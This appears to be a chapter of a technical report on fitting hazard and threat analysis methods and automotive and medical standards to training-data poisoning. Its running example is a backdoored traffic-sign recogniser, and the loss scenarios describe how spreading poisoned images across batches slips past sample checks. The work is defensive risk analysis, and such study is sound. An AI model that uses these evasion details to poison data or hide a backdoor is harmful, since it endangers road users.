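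| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The annotator denies having made the changes, and no log proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Someone works out from the recogniser which photos it trained on |
| Denial of service | Availability | Someone slows the recogniser until its answers come too late |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An annotator gains access to the carmaker's own storage |

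Mauri and Damiani try the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Devices at each site collect the measurements and sign them cryptographically, so any later change to a measurement can be detected. The training data need integrity and authenticity, so the relevant threats are tampering and spoofing. Mauri and Damiani then draw a *threat tree*, a diagram of the conditions under which a threat could succeed. For tampering, it has one branch for injecting false measurements and another for changing the labels on real ones. The signatures rule out injection but not false labels, because the energy company adds the labels after the devices have signed the data.

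If the carmaker's fleet cameras signed every photo, the attacker couldn't paste the mark onto an image without breaking its signature. They could still change labels, but they would have to use a trigger that some stop signs already had, such as a common sticker. Camera signatures would make the attack harder without preventing it, and they would not protect the public dataset.

The paper ranks threats with DREAD, which rates each one by its damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. It acknowledges that DREAD is subjective and can give inconsistent results, and uses it only for a quick first assessment. It also suggests using the severity from the FMEA as the minimum severity for the threat. With a severity of 10 for the poisoning row, the carmaker's security team couldn't treat the same attack as a minor threat.

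The solar power example shows that the method can find a gap that signatures leave. Mauri and Damiani didn't compare it with an ordinary FMEA or another security method, so it is unclear how much more their method finds. They also say no team can list every failure at the first attempt, and recommend repeating the analysis as new attacks become known.

### FMVEA

Failure modes, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA), which Christoph Schmittner and colleagues proposed in 2014, records attacks in the same worksheet as ordinary failures. An FMEA row lists a cause, the failure mode it produces, and the resulting effect. An FMVEA row for an attack replaces the failure mode with a *threat mode*, which the analyst can take from the STRIDE list. It also names a *vulnerability*, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and a *threat agent*, the person or group who might exploit it.

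For the carmaker, the entries might read:

- **Vulnerability:** annotators can change images as well as labels, and nobody compares the returned images with the originals.
- **Threat agent:** an employee of the labelling firm, or someone who pays one.
- **Threat mode:** tampering with training data.
- **Effect:** H-1, as before.

In FMVEA, the analyst keeps the severity rating but estimates the likelihood of an attack from the attacker's motivation and capability, how easily they can reach the system, and how familiar its technology is. The carmaker can roughly assess each factor without knowing how often attacks happen. Annotators have easy access because they handle the images every day. Their motivation is harder to judge, and the likelihood is still an estimate.

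Naming the vulnerability can help the team find a practical remedy. The carmaker can't do much about strangers' motives, but it can stop annotators from editing images, since they only need to add labels. An ordinary FMEA row that lists "malicious annotator" as the cause might lead the team to consider background checks and overlook this simpler remedy.

### One row at a time

Safety engineers have long objected that FMEA examines failures one at a time. The backdoor causes harm only if the annotator poisons the data, the checks miss it, and someone later puts the mark on a sign. Each event may look unlikely or harmless on its own row. Rows can also depend on each other. The labelling team may rely on the acceptance test to catch bad labels, while the test team assumes that the test labels are correct. If the same firm labels both the training and test images, one attacker can corrupt both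 sets of labels.

FMEA teams also commonly assume that incoming parts are sound unless past deliveries suggest otherwise. This keeps a factory's worksheet manageable, because the supplier does its own analysis. In the carmaker's pipeline, the incoming parts are labelled images, which a supplier's employee may have tampered with.

Detection is also difficult to rate because an attacker may change methods when an engineer adds an inspection, which a worn machine doesn't do. If the carmaker starts searching its images for yellow squares, the attacker can use a different mark. A lower detection rating may therefore be out of date soon after the team records it.

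The extensions partly address this. A team can list a malicious annotator in the cause column without them, but STRIDE-AI and FMVEA both make this more likely. Threat trees also show how several conditions combine, which a single row can't. But FMVEA still rates each row separately, and neither method predicts how an attacker will respond to a new control.

Both methods also depend on what the team thinks of. In its FMEA standard, the engineering society SAE (2026) describes clear links between entries as a way to ensure that no potential failure mode is overlooked. A team can use these links to find a known effect with no recorded cause, but it still has to think of the cause itself.

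H-1 can occur even when no step fails. The annotators' sample check, the file checks and the acceptance test might all work as specified, and a manager might then approve the recogniser because every result looks good. The worksheet has no obvious row for that decision, whereas STPA starts from such decisions.

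## Recording poisoning in system-theoretic process analysis

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), an analyst can record the manager's approval of the poisoned recogniser as unsafe even though no step in the pipeline has failed. In the accident model behind STPA, safety depends on people, software and organisations controlling a system's behaviour so that it stays within safe limits. Accidents happen when they fail to do this, and a broken part is only one possible reason.

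The *STPA Handbook* describes a flight simulator whose brake pedals broke, although those in the real aircraft did not. The simulator's software left out the small nose-down movement that pilots feel as an aircraft comes to a stop, so they braked harder and longer than necessary. The best remedy was to add the missing movement.

### Control loops and unsafe control actions

A control loop consists of a *controller* and the *controlled process* it acts on. The controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, sends *control actions* and receives *feedback*. It uses the feedback to form a *process model*, its current representation of the process, and a *control algorithm* selects actions based on this model.

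*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a spacecraft lander as an example. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a false touchdown signal in mid-air. This feedback made the computer's process model show the craft as on the ground. The computer then disabled the thrusters, which would have been sensible after a real landing, and the lander crashed.

An STPA has four steps:

1. Define the losses, hazards and safety constraints. The carmaker already has L-1 (injury in a collision), H-1 (the car enters a junction without stopping where it must) and SC-1 (the car must stop there).
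2. Draw the *control structure*, a diagram of the control loops and how they connect.
3. Go through each control action and find the contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. These are the *unsafe control actions*.
4. Write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe one would not take effect, and derive further constraints from them.

Unsafe control actions come in four types. For the speed controller's command "brake", they could be:

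| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | It does not brake as the car approaches a stop sign |
| The controller gives the command | It brakes hard on an open motorway with a lorry close behind |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It brakes so late that the car stops in the middle of the junction |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It releases the brakes while the car is still rolling towards the junction |

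At a marked stop sign, the backdoor causes the first type. The analyst would write "the speed controller does not brake when the car approaches a stop sign" and give "the recogniser reports a speed limit" as the scenario. This is correct, but it leaves out how the recogniser acquired the backdoor, because the labelling firm isn't in the diagram.

### When the cause is an adversary

Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. The analyst still starts from losses and works backwards. According to the *STPA Handbook*, the analyst draws the control structure and finds unsafe control actions in the same way for safety and security. The main change is in the loss scenarios, where the analyst also considers people who cause an unsafe control action on purpose.

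Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in intent, so one remedy may prevent both. This often holds for the carmaker. For example, comparing the images returned by the labelling firm with the originals would catch both damage from a faulty annotation tool and a mark added by an attacker, either of which could otherwise go unnoticed.

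Intent affects which scenarios are plausible, because an attacker can arrange coincidences that an analyst considering only accidents could reasonably dismiss. Plain STPA also gives little guidance on what attackers want, what they can do and where they can get in, so the analyst has to supply that knowledge.

### Drawing the development process

Most published analyses would miss the labelling firm because they cover only the system in operation. Qi and colleagues searched for work that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, found 144 papers and kept the 31 that really combined the two subjects. Only two of the 31 modelled the development process. Both concerned autonomous vehicles and analysed safety together with security. Only five of the 31 covered security at all. The survey is from 2023, so practice may have changed since.

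Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA that adds control loops for data preparation, training and evaluation to the usual loop for operation. Developers are the controllers in these loops, and each stage passes its product to the next. An analyst who finds a fault in operation can trace it back through the stages. DeepSTPA also analyses the model's individual layers.

It keeps the four types of unsafe control action but adds the subcategories "Wrong", "Invalid", "Incomplete" and "Perturbed" to the type in which giving the command causes the hazard. Qi and colleagues barely define these words. Here is one way to apply them to a developer who supplies poisoned training data:

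| Subcategory | Example of poisoning |
|---|---|
| Wrong | Stop signs carry the label "speed limit" |
| Invalid | Labels name a class of sign that does not exist |
| Incomplete | Someone has removed the photos of snow-covered stop signs |
| Perturbed | Someone has altered the pixels but left a correct label |

The carmaker's 100 images are both Perturbed and Wrong, since the attacker changed the pixels and the labels. An attacker would usually avoid Invalid data because a simple file check can reject it.

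Qi and colleagues' worked example contains no attacker. It is an emergency-braking system that learns by trial and error in simulation, so developers prepare driving scenarios and a *reward function*, the formula that scores the system's behaviour, instead of labelled images. The unsafe control actions in development include an incomplete reward function and a wrong training setting, both of which they attribute to human error. Poisoning could be added where the prepared scenarios are passed to training. Someone with access to them could delete every case in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the system might then never learn to brake in that situation. The category would be Incomplete, as it is for the incomplete reward function, but the loss scenario would describe a deliberate attack instead of human error.

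Some entries for individual layers fit STPA less well. In one, a filter covers too large an area or moves in steps that are too big, so the network extracts too little information. Under the handbook's definitions, this design flaw would be a cause of an unsafe control action, not an unsafe control action itself. The carmaker can use the development loops without this part of DeepSTPA.

Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than plain STPA, but their comparison is weak evidence. They rated both methods themselves on six attributes, giving plain STPA "Partially" and DeepSTPA "Comprehensively" for how fully each identifies hazards and their causes. Their baseline was another team's published analysis of an emergency-braking system, so the analysts differed as well as the methods. No independent group tried both methods on the same system. The claim that plain STPA cannot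 find developers' errors is also too strong, since two of the surveyed papers had already modelled development and the handbook counts development processes as a means of control. Still, an analyst is unlikely to find poisoning in a diagram that starts after training, and DeepSTPA makes it harder to draw such a diagram.

### "Admit this batch"

At the carmaker, a data curator decides which data go into the training set. The labelling firm returns its work in batches of 10,000 images. With illustrative figures, the curator's control loop looks like this:

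| Element | In the carmaker's pipeline |
|---|---|
| Controller | The data curator |
| Control action | "Admit this batch" |
| Controlled process | The training set and, through it, the recogniser |
| Feedback | Validation reports: file checks, errors in a sample of 100 labels, and the recogniser's accuracy after training |
| Process model | "This batch contains genuine photos with honest labels" |
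| Control algorithm | Admit the batch if the files are sound and no more than 3 of the 100 sampled labels are wrong |

The manager who approves the recogniser for release is a controller above the curator, and sets the curator's rules and deadlines. Below them is the car on the road, where the speed controller uses the recogniser's output as feedback. The poison can therefore mislead both the curator, who sees a good report on a poisoned batch, and later the speed controller, which receives "speed limit" for a stop sign.

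Three unsafe control actions follow:

- **UCA-1 (giving the command):** The curator admits a batch that teaches the recogniser to misread stop signs with a certain mark [H-1].
- **UCA-2 (too early):** The curator admits a batch before all its checks have finished, and the batch contains such images [H-1].
- **UCA-3 (not giving the command):** The curator does not admit a batch when the recogniser needs its images to learn to read marked stop signs correctly [H-1].

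Admitting a batch takes a moment, so the type that concerns duration doesn't apply here. It would apply if the carmaker gave the firm standing permission to add data and didn't revoke it after a security breach there.

### When the reports are falsely reassuring

The next step is to explain why a careful curator would do any of these things.

**LS-1: the sample looks normal (UCA-1).** About 1% of the firm's labels are wrong by accident, so even a clean batch has about a 2% chance of failing by having more than 3 errors in its sample of 100. If the attacker puts all 100 poisoned images in one batch, the error rate doubles, but the chance of failing is still only about 14%. If they spread the images evenly over five batches, each batch has about a 3% chance of failing, and they would lose only 20 images if one were rejected.

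**LS-2: accuracy improves (UCA-1).** In a batch of 10,000 images, 100 are poisoned and nearly all the rest are good. Training on the batch raises the recogniser's accuracy on ordinary signs from, say, 98.0% to 98.2%. The accuracy report is correct, but the curator takes it as proof that the batch is sound.

**LS-3: the firm has a good record (UCA-2).** The attacker does not tamper with the first ten batches. The reports on those batches are all good, so when a deadline approaches, the curator admits the eleventh batch before anyone has finished checking it. The feedback on the earlier batches was accurate but contained no information about the eleventh.

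**LS-4: a poisoned recogniser checks the new data (UCA-3).** The carmaker uses last year's recogniser to look for wrong labels. That recogniser already has the backdoor, so it classifies marked stop signs as speed limits, which matches the attacker's labels. When a clean batch contains marked stop signs with the right label, the report lists them as errors, and the curator rejects the images that could have weakened the backdoor.

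Analysts also have to consider safe control actions that don't take effect. In **LS-5**, the curator rejects a poisoned batch, but a script has already copied it into the folder that the training program reads. The recogniser is trained on the batch even though the validation report correctly lists it as rejected.

Each scenario leads to a constraint:

| Constraint | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| SC-2: Before the curator admits a batch, someone must compare every returned image with the original | LS-1, LS-2 |
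| SC-3: People outside the labelling firm must investigate every stop sign in the sample that has another label, however low the total error rate is | LS-1 |
| SC-4: The curator must not admit a batch until all its checks have finished, whatever the supplier's record | LS-3 |
| SC-5: The curator must not reject images on the basis of an older recogniser's output alone | LS-4 |
| SC-6: The training program must read only batches that the curator has admitted | LS-5 |

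SC-2 would expose a mark that the attacker added to the image, but not one already on the sign when the camera photographed it. SC-3 helps only if the sample includes a poisoned image. The carmaker could also add a constraint in the car, for example that the speed controller must not rely on the recogniser alone where the map shows a stop sign. This would also help with snow and honest labelling mistakes, as long as the map was correct.

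The FMEA row for the same attack listed similar remedies. STPA also explains why a competent person would let the images through, and it covers the rejection of good data, which had no row in the FMEA worksheet.

### Text-to-image models

Few studies have applied both FMEA and STPA to a training pipeline. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) did so for text-to-image models. They analyzed three areas with each method: processing the training data, integrating the model into a product, and an artist's use of the product. They had not built such models themselves, so they gathered information from interviews with eight industry experts and workshops with 15 artists. The first author led the analyses and spent about 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each area.

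| Area | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 |
| Integration | 14 | 16 |
| Use | 11 | 9 |

Each method produced 47 entries, but the totals are a poor measure of which method is better, because one failure mode can cover several unsafe control actions and the researchers call their lists illustrative. The methods differ more in the kinds of problem they found. In data processing, the FMEA examined the filters one by one and found, for example, that a filter for non-English text could remove new English words used by particular social groups. STPA found this too, but it also found problems between teams, such as a responsible-AI team that sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. In integration, the product team received no feedback from the filter that screens finished images.

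The study covers attacks only briefly. The researchers followed data from the chosen source datasets to the finished training set but excluded the collection of the source data, where a poisoned web image would enter. In the data-processing STPA, they drew six control actions but analysed only the four that did not concern source data collection. None of the researchers had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering, and they note that a list of failures that haven't happened yet is hard to validate.

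A follow-up paper, *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), applied STPA to text-to-image tools for storyboards, a sepsis warning system for premature babies and an automated insulin pump. The lead author again did the analysis, then checked the results against the literature and with experts. In these diagrams, teams are often the controllers and a dataset can be a controlled process, much as in the curator's loop.

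Two of the follow-up's findings are useful for analysing poisoning. It found that model developers often use datasets that other people collected earlier, with no feedback loop between the two groups. If the compilers of the public sign dataset that the carmaker uses discover tampered images next year, they may have no way of telling the carmaker. The follow-up also found loss scenarios in which retraining or updates change a model faster than its safeguards are updated. An annual safety review would not protect a recogniser that the carmaker retrains every month, because a model trained on a poisoned batch could enter service long before the next review.

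### Learned control policies

The carmaker's recogniser only handles perception, and a separate controller works the brakes. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The result, called a *policy*, can combine perception and control in one neural network, so that an analyst has no separate parts to draw. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the task into phases, tests the policy in each phase under difficult conditions, and uses the failures found to change the policy's training.

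The test used a simulated delivery drone in a forest, with three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Most of the results concern obstacle avoidance. The drone got past a single tree on every flight in still air, on 95% of flights in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, and on 55% at 9 metres per second. With three trees clustered together and no wind, it succeeded on 90% of flights.

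Even when the success rate was 100%, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. Senczyszyn and colleagues had defined this as a hazard, but a tester who counted only successful flights would have missed it. The researchers still considered the drone safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second with similar obstacles, which is hard to reconcile with their own minimum distance. They changed the training to include more wind and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report the results.

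RL-STPA makes loss scenarios measurable, which would help the carmaker. A team could test the car with half-covered signs, fog or delayed camera images and record how often it stops. Senczyszyn and colleagues vary wind, sensor noise and faults in the controls, but do not test poisoned training. They acknowledge that systematic testing may miss rare cases. A backdoor that responds to one particular mark would probably go undetected in these tests unless someone included that mark.

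### Cost, expertise and priorities

An STPA takes time. The text-to-image study took 10 to 12 hours to apply one method to one area, after the interviews and workshops, and the researchers did not call the result a full analysis. Qi and colleagues rate the cost of DeepSTPA as high. The carmaker would need to analyse the public dataset, its own storage and drivers' corrections as well as the labelling firm. This work seems reasonable for a car that can kill someone, but a small company with a less dangerous product might not think so.

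Language models can speed up listing hazards. Hong and colleagues used one to list 1,159 hazards for their hiking-trail application in a few minutes, for less than $2. Merging similar entries reduced the list to 50, with a person supervising how finely to separate them. People still had to decide which hazards mattered.

In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) automated part of STPA-Sec for medical devices. Their tool looks up known software vulnerabilities and uses a language model to write attack scenarios from them. For one device that examines photographs of the retina, they estimate that the work takes 5.5 hours by hand and about three minutes with the tool. Only 36 of the 57 vulnerabilities it selected across five devices proved relevant on manual review, so an analyst has to check its output. The tool also covers only false data sent to a finished model, not poisoned training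 data. Extending it to poisoning would take more than a change of prompt, because a database of software vulnerabilities does not include threats such as a dishonest annotator at a labelling firm.

The dependence on what analysts know is a more serious objection than the cost. Walsh and colleagues tested it in a wargame about drones guarding a military base. A defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures, while an attacking team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a modified version. The attackers devised 21 attacks. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. For example, the drones automatically investigated ambiguous signals, so the attackers could lure them away from the real threat, and the defenders had no countermeasure.

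Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks. The wargame supports this only partly, because no other defending team used a different method for comparison. It also shows how much the analysis depends on what the diagram includes. The presentation names poisoned training data as a new danger for systems with AI, but none of the 20 attacks it lists involves poisoning. The diagram included the operator, the software and the drones in service, but not the process that trained the vision model.

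*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way of writing loss scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. This method should help a team notice that it has considered false feedback for one control action but not for another. It can't help the team identify a kind of attack that none of them has heard of. The carmaker should therefore include someone who knows the poisoning literature, and add scenarios that its safety engineers might not think of, such as clean-label poisoning.

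STPA also doesn't rank its scenarios by likelihood. The *STPA Handbook* suggests giving priority to results that trace to the most important losses, but all of the carmaker's scenarios trace to L-1, and so do worn brakes and snow on a sign. A guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, treats prioritisation as an extension to the method's four steps. One advantage of leaving out likelihood is that nobody has to invent an occurrence rating for an attack that has no known frequency. But the carmaker can't meet every constraint at once, and to decide which to meet first, it needs some estimate of how easily an attacker could cause each scenario.

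## How safety and security standards rate a deliberate attack

The carmaker has to decide how urgent poisoning is compared with worn brakes, snow and honest labelling mistakes. Engineers usually compare risks by how bad the harm is and how often it happens, but nobody knows how often attackers poison sign recognisers. That suggests an argument that engineers can't rate such an attack at all:

1. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood.
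2. Engineers estimate likelihood from past frequency.
3. An attacker adapts, so past frequency misleads.
4. Engineers therefore can't rate the risk of an attack.

Safety standards usually define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the EU's AI Act does the same. This definition is reasonable, but a team can set priorities without quantifying likelihood, and some standards take that approach.

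The second premise is too strong. Engineers also estimate likelihood from physical models, tests and expert judgement, because a new design has no failure history. Software bugs don't have a failure rate like that of brakes, because a bug is in every copy of the program from the first day and does harm whenever the car meets the conditions that trigger it.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the attack. Google counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter within a few months, so it could reasonably expect more. For a rare attack on a labelling firm, records are much less informative. Suppose the carmaker finds no recorded attack on 100 such firms over ten years, or 1,000 firm-years. By a common statistical rule, the upper limit of the yearly rate is then about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But this assumes that someone noticed every attack. If only one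 in ten is noticed, the limit rises to 3% a year. At that rate, a given firm has a 26% chance of at least one attack in ten years. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will be no more motivated than past ones, which is doubtful once millions of cars depend on the images.

Past frequency is a poor basis for rating this attack, as the argument shows. But the argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because the carmaker can still judge how bad the result would be and how hard the attack would be to carry out.

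### ISO 26262: rigour without a failure rate

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, analysts rate each hazard on three scales. *Severity* runs from S0 to S3, where S3 means life-threatening or fatal injuries. *Exposure*, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. *Controllability*, from C0 to C3, is how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm.

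A table converts the three ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), from A to D. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the same result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

In H-1, the car enters a junction without stopping. A side collision with a lorry could kill, so severity is S3. Cars meet stop signs on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. If nobody in the car is ready to brake, controllability is C3 and the hazard gets ASIL D. With an attentive driver, controllability might be C2, and the hazard would get ASIL C.

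The situation to rate for exposure is a junction where the car must stop. Because the attacker's mark is part of the cause of the failure, exposure should not be limited to stop signs that bear it. An analyst could easily make this mistake, which would give E1 and lower the level to ASIL A.

None of the three ratings is a failure rate. The standard sets numerical targets for hardware that fails at random, such as less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for ASIL D. It sets none for design errors, because nobody can measure how often engineers make a particular mistake. Instead, a higher ASIL requires more rigorous methods of design, review and testing. This approach does not depend on the second premise, and it suits a backdoor in one respect, because a backdoor, like a design error, is present in every copy of the software.

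The ASIL rating doesn't help the carmaker rank causes, though, because poisoning, label noise and faulty brake software all lead to H-1 and therefore start from ASIL D. The extra rigour also targets unintentional mistakes. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers cybersecurity only at its interface with functional safety. A carmaker could follow every ASIL D method without considering whether an annotator might want to cause a crash.

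### ISO/SAE 21434: how easy the attack is

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), expresses the risk of a deliberate attack in terms of impact and *attack feasibility*, the ease of carrying out the attack successfully. This assessment is called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA).

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes a method in which analysts rate the impact on road users from negligible to severe and the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high, then combine the two into a risk value from 1 to 5. The criteria for safety impact come from ISO 26262, as *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes in an example about automatic headlights. H-1 should therefore receive the highest severity rating under both standards.

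The standard doesn't prescribe one way of rating feasibility, but it gives three examples. The most detailed adds up points for five factors. A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. Here are two people who might poison the carmaker's images. The points come from the standard's example scale, while the choice of levels is illustrative:

| Factor | Annotator already at the firm | Outsider who must first get hired |
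|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month (4) | Up to six months (17) |
| Expertise | Proficient (3) | Proficient (3) |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted (3) | Restricted (3) |
| Window of opportunity | Easy (1) | Easy (1) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Standard (0) |
| Total and feasibility | 11, high | 24, low |
| Risk value at severe impact | 5 | 3 |

The two columns rate the same poison and differ only in time, and one step on the time scale adds 13 points. Breier and Hou criticise this sensitivity in their own field, attacks on a car's chips. They found that one such attack could receive any of the four ratings, depending on who the attacker was and how much other researchers had already published.

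If several attack paths lead to the same harm, the standard lets analysts use the highest feasibility among them. An outsider could also bribe an existing annotator, so the carmaker should plan for a risk value of 5.

The simplest of the three methods rates feasibility only by how the attacker reaches the target. Network access counts as high feasibility and physical access as very low. Poisoned images arrive over a network, which would give a risk value of 5. But someone also has to put the mark on a physical sign, and rating the attack by that step would give a 2. Neither value is satisfactory, because the categories describe access to the vehicle's electronics, which don't include a roadside sign.

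Feasibility ratings can also go out of date quickly. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) describes how an attacker can feed false measurements into a car's internal network after learning what normal measurements look like. Because the attacker needs less information than before, the feasibility rating rises from low to high. A published method for poisoning sign recognisers could similarly make that attack suddenly easier, even if the carmaker changed nothing.

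The same paper found that the standard calculation gave its stealthy attack and four conventional ones the same maximum risk value, although they differed substantially in how easily monitors could detect them. The researchers therefore add a version that accounts for detectability. A standard TARA would also leave out how hard the backdoor is to detect, which the team gave the worst possible rating in its FMEA.

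Feasibility measures how easy an attack is, not how likely it is. Dropping a stone from a motorway bridge takes no skill or special equipment, but very few people do it. The five factors leave out motive, so ratings based on them can be too high for easy attacks that nobody wants to carry out. Overrating an attack is probably better than underrating it when the result could be fatal. Feasibility is also a better measure than frequency when the attacker adapts, because a team that rates the easiest path has already assumed that the attacker will look for it. Whenever the team closes a path, it must rate the remaining ones again.

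The ISO/SAE 21434 counterpart to the ASIL is the *cybersecurity assurance level*. HORIBA MIRA's *Global Platform Update on ISO SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes it as a way to justify how broad and deep the security work should be. But the standard's example bases the level on impact and the attacker's type of access, so the roadside sign causes the same difficulty.

### ISO 14971: when severity decides

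ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, uses the ordinary definition of risk, with probability and severity. Its users often split the probability of harm into two factors:

$$P = P_1 \times P_2$$

$P_1$ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and $P_2$ is the probability that it then leads to harm. For a device that examines photographs of the retina, $P_1$ might be the chance that a backdoor makes the device miss a disease, and $P_2$ the chance that the patient loses sight as a result. Doctors can estimate $P_2$ from experience with late diagnoses, but nobody can estimate $P_1$ for a deliberate attack.

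If a team can't estimate the probability of harm, the standard requires it to list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate and control the risk. Guidance on the standard has long given sabotage, tampering and software failure as examples of events whose probability is very hard to estimate. Teams commonly set $P_1$ to 1, which assumes that the hazardous situation will occur, so the severity of the harm largely determines the priority.

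This is the most cautious of the three approaches, and it doesn't require guessing about attackers. But it puts every fatal scenario with an unknown probability at the top of the ranking. If the carmaker used it, bribing an annotator would rank the same as an attack that only a large intelligence agency could carry out. Under a strict reading, making the attack harder also doesn't improve the rating, because $P_1$ stays at 1 whatever the team does.

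For the same 100 images, the approaches give these priorities:

| Approach | Ratings | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, nobody ready to brake | S3, E4, C3 | ASIL D, the highest level |
| ISO/SAE 21434, existing annotator | Severe impact, high feasibility | 5 out of 5 |
| ISO/SAE 21434, outsider who must get hired | Severe impact, low feasibility | 3 out of 5 |
| ISO/SAE 21434, rated by physical access to the sign | Severe impact, very low feasibility | 2 out of 5 |
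| ISO 14971 practice, $P_1$ set to 1 | Possible death | Highest |

The severity is the same in all five rows. The ratings differ because each approach replaces the missing frequency in its own way and, within ISO/SAE 21434, because they rest on different assumptions about an unidentified attacker. A hazard log that records only "risk: 3" is therefore of little use. It should also record which attacker the team assumed.

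### Letting experts rank the attacks

Bitton, Maman and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University and the technology company NEC tried another way of replacing frequency. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), they had security experts rank the attributes of attacks on machine learning and used the rankings to give each attack a severity score.

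They begin with 15 assets in a typical production pipeline, including data labelling and data validation as separate items. They also list 11 kinds of access an attacker might have, which is more precise than a choice between "network" and "physical". The carmaker's attacker would need at least two of them: access to the labelled data and the ability to manipulate what a sensor captures, in this case by putting the mark on a sign.

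The scores rely on the *analytic hierarchy process*, a general method for turning pairwise judgements into weights. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

1. Experts compare three attributes, two at a time. They judge impact twice as important as ease of access, and ease of access twice as important as reliability.
2. To be consistent, they should also judge impact four times as important as reliability. The method measures how far their answers depart from this.
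3. The weights are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.
4. Each attack gets a score from 0 to 10 on each attribute, and the weighted average is its severity.

In a hypothetical example, the backdoor scores 9 for impact, 3 for ease of access and 8 for reliability, while a sticker that fools an unpoisoned recogniser scores 6, 9 and 5. Under the experts' weights, the backdoor ranks first, with 7.1 against 6.7. If the experts had judged access as important as impact, and each of them twice as important as reliability, the sticker would have ranked first, with 7.0 against 6.4.

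The ranking therefore depends on which experts take part. The consistency check shows whether their judgements agree with each other, but experts who share a misconception can still be consistent. The rankings also date from 2021, before the 250-document experiments on language models. A severity score for a type of attack doesn't account for the carmaker's own circumstances, such as whether its annotators can edit images.

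Bitton and colleagues partly address that last problem by adding machine-learning attacks to MulVAL, a tool that graphs the sequences of steps an attacker could take to move through a company's computers. They point out that such tools treat all files alike, whereas someone who alters training data can affect decisions far beyond the computer that stores it. For the carmaker, such a graph could show how an attacker with a stolen password at the labelling firm could affect the brakes. The expert scores are useful as a second opinion on a TARA, especially when two analysts disagree, but they have no better basis than the five feasibility factors.

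### Dataset safety under ISO/PAS 8800

Both automotive standards predate the current guidance on machine learning in cars. In December 2024, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extended two standards to AI: ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise because a function isn't good enough for its task, even though nothing has broken. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), the new document covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the complete vehicle function and the parts without AI.

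ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis, so the carmaker would take H-1 and its ASIL from elsewhere. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document also assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over.

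The new element for poisoning is a *dataset safety analysis*. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report for the British standards body BSI, lists the mandatory steps. The team defines a life cycle for its datasets and chooses the properties the datasets need. It then looks for *insufficiencies*, or ways the data could fall short, and works out their root causes and whether they could violate a safety requirement. Finally, it writes dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies and links each one to the safety requirement it supports.

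Hawkins's example is a traffic-sign recogniser trained on about 52,000 images from German roads. One of its safety requirements is to detect stop signs in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. A recogniser with a backdoor could meet this easily, since very few stop signs carry the mark that triggers it. In the example, labelling errors are attributed to human error, and a random sample of the labels is checked. The recogniser's training also starts from the weights of a model built for an autonomous truck, which could also introduce a backdoor.

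One mandatory requirement that Hawkins lists could cover a backdoor. Verification must provide confidence that the system has no unintended functions or properties, and the carmaker doesn't intend the system to respond to a secret mark. But the checks in the example concern conditions such as fog, glare and partly hidden signs, so they would find a backdoor only by luck.

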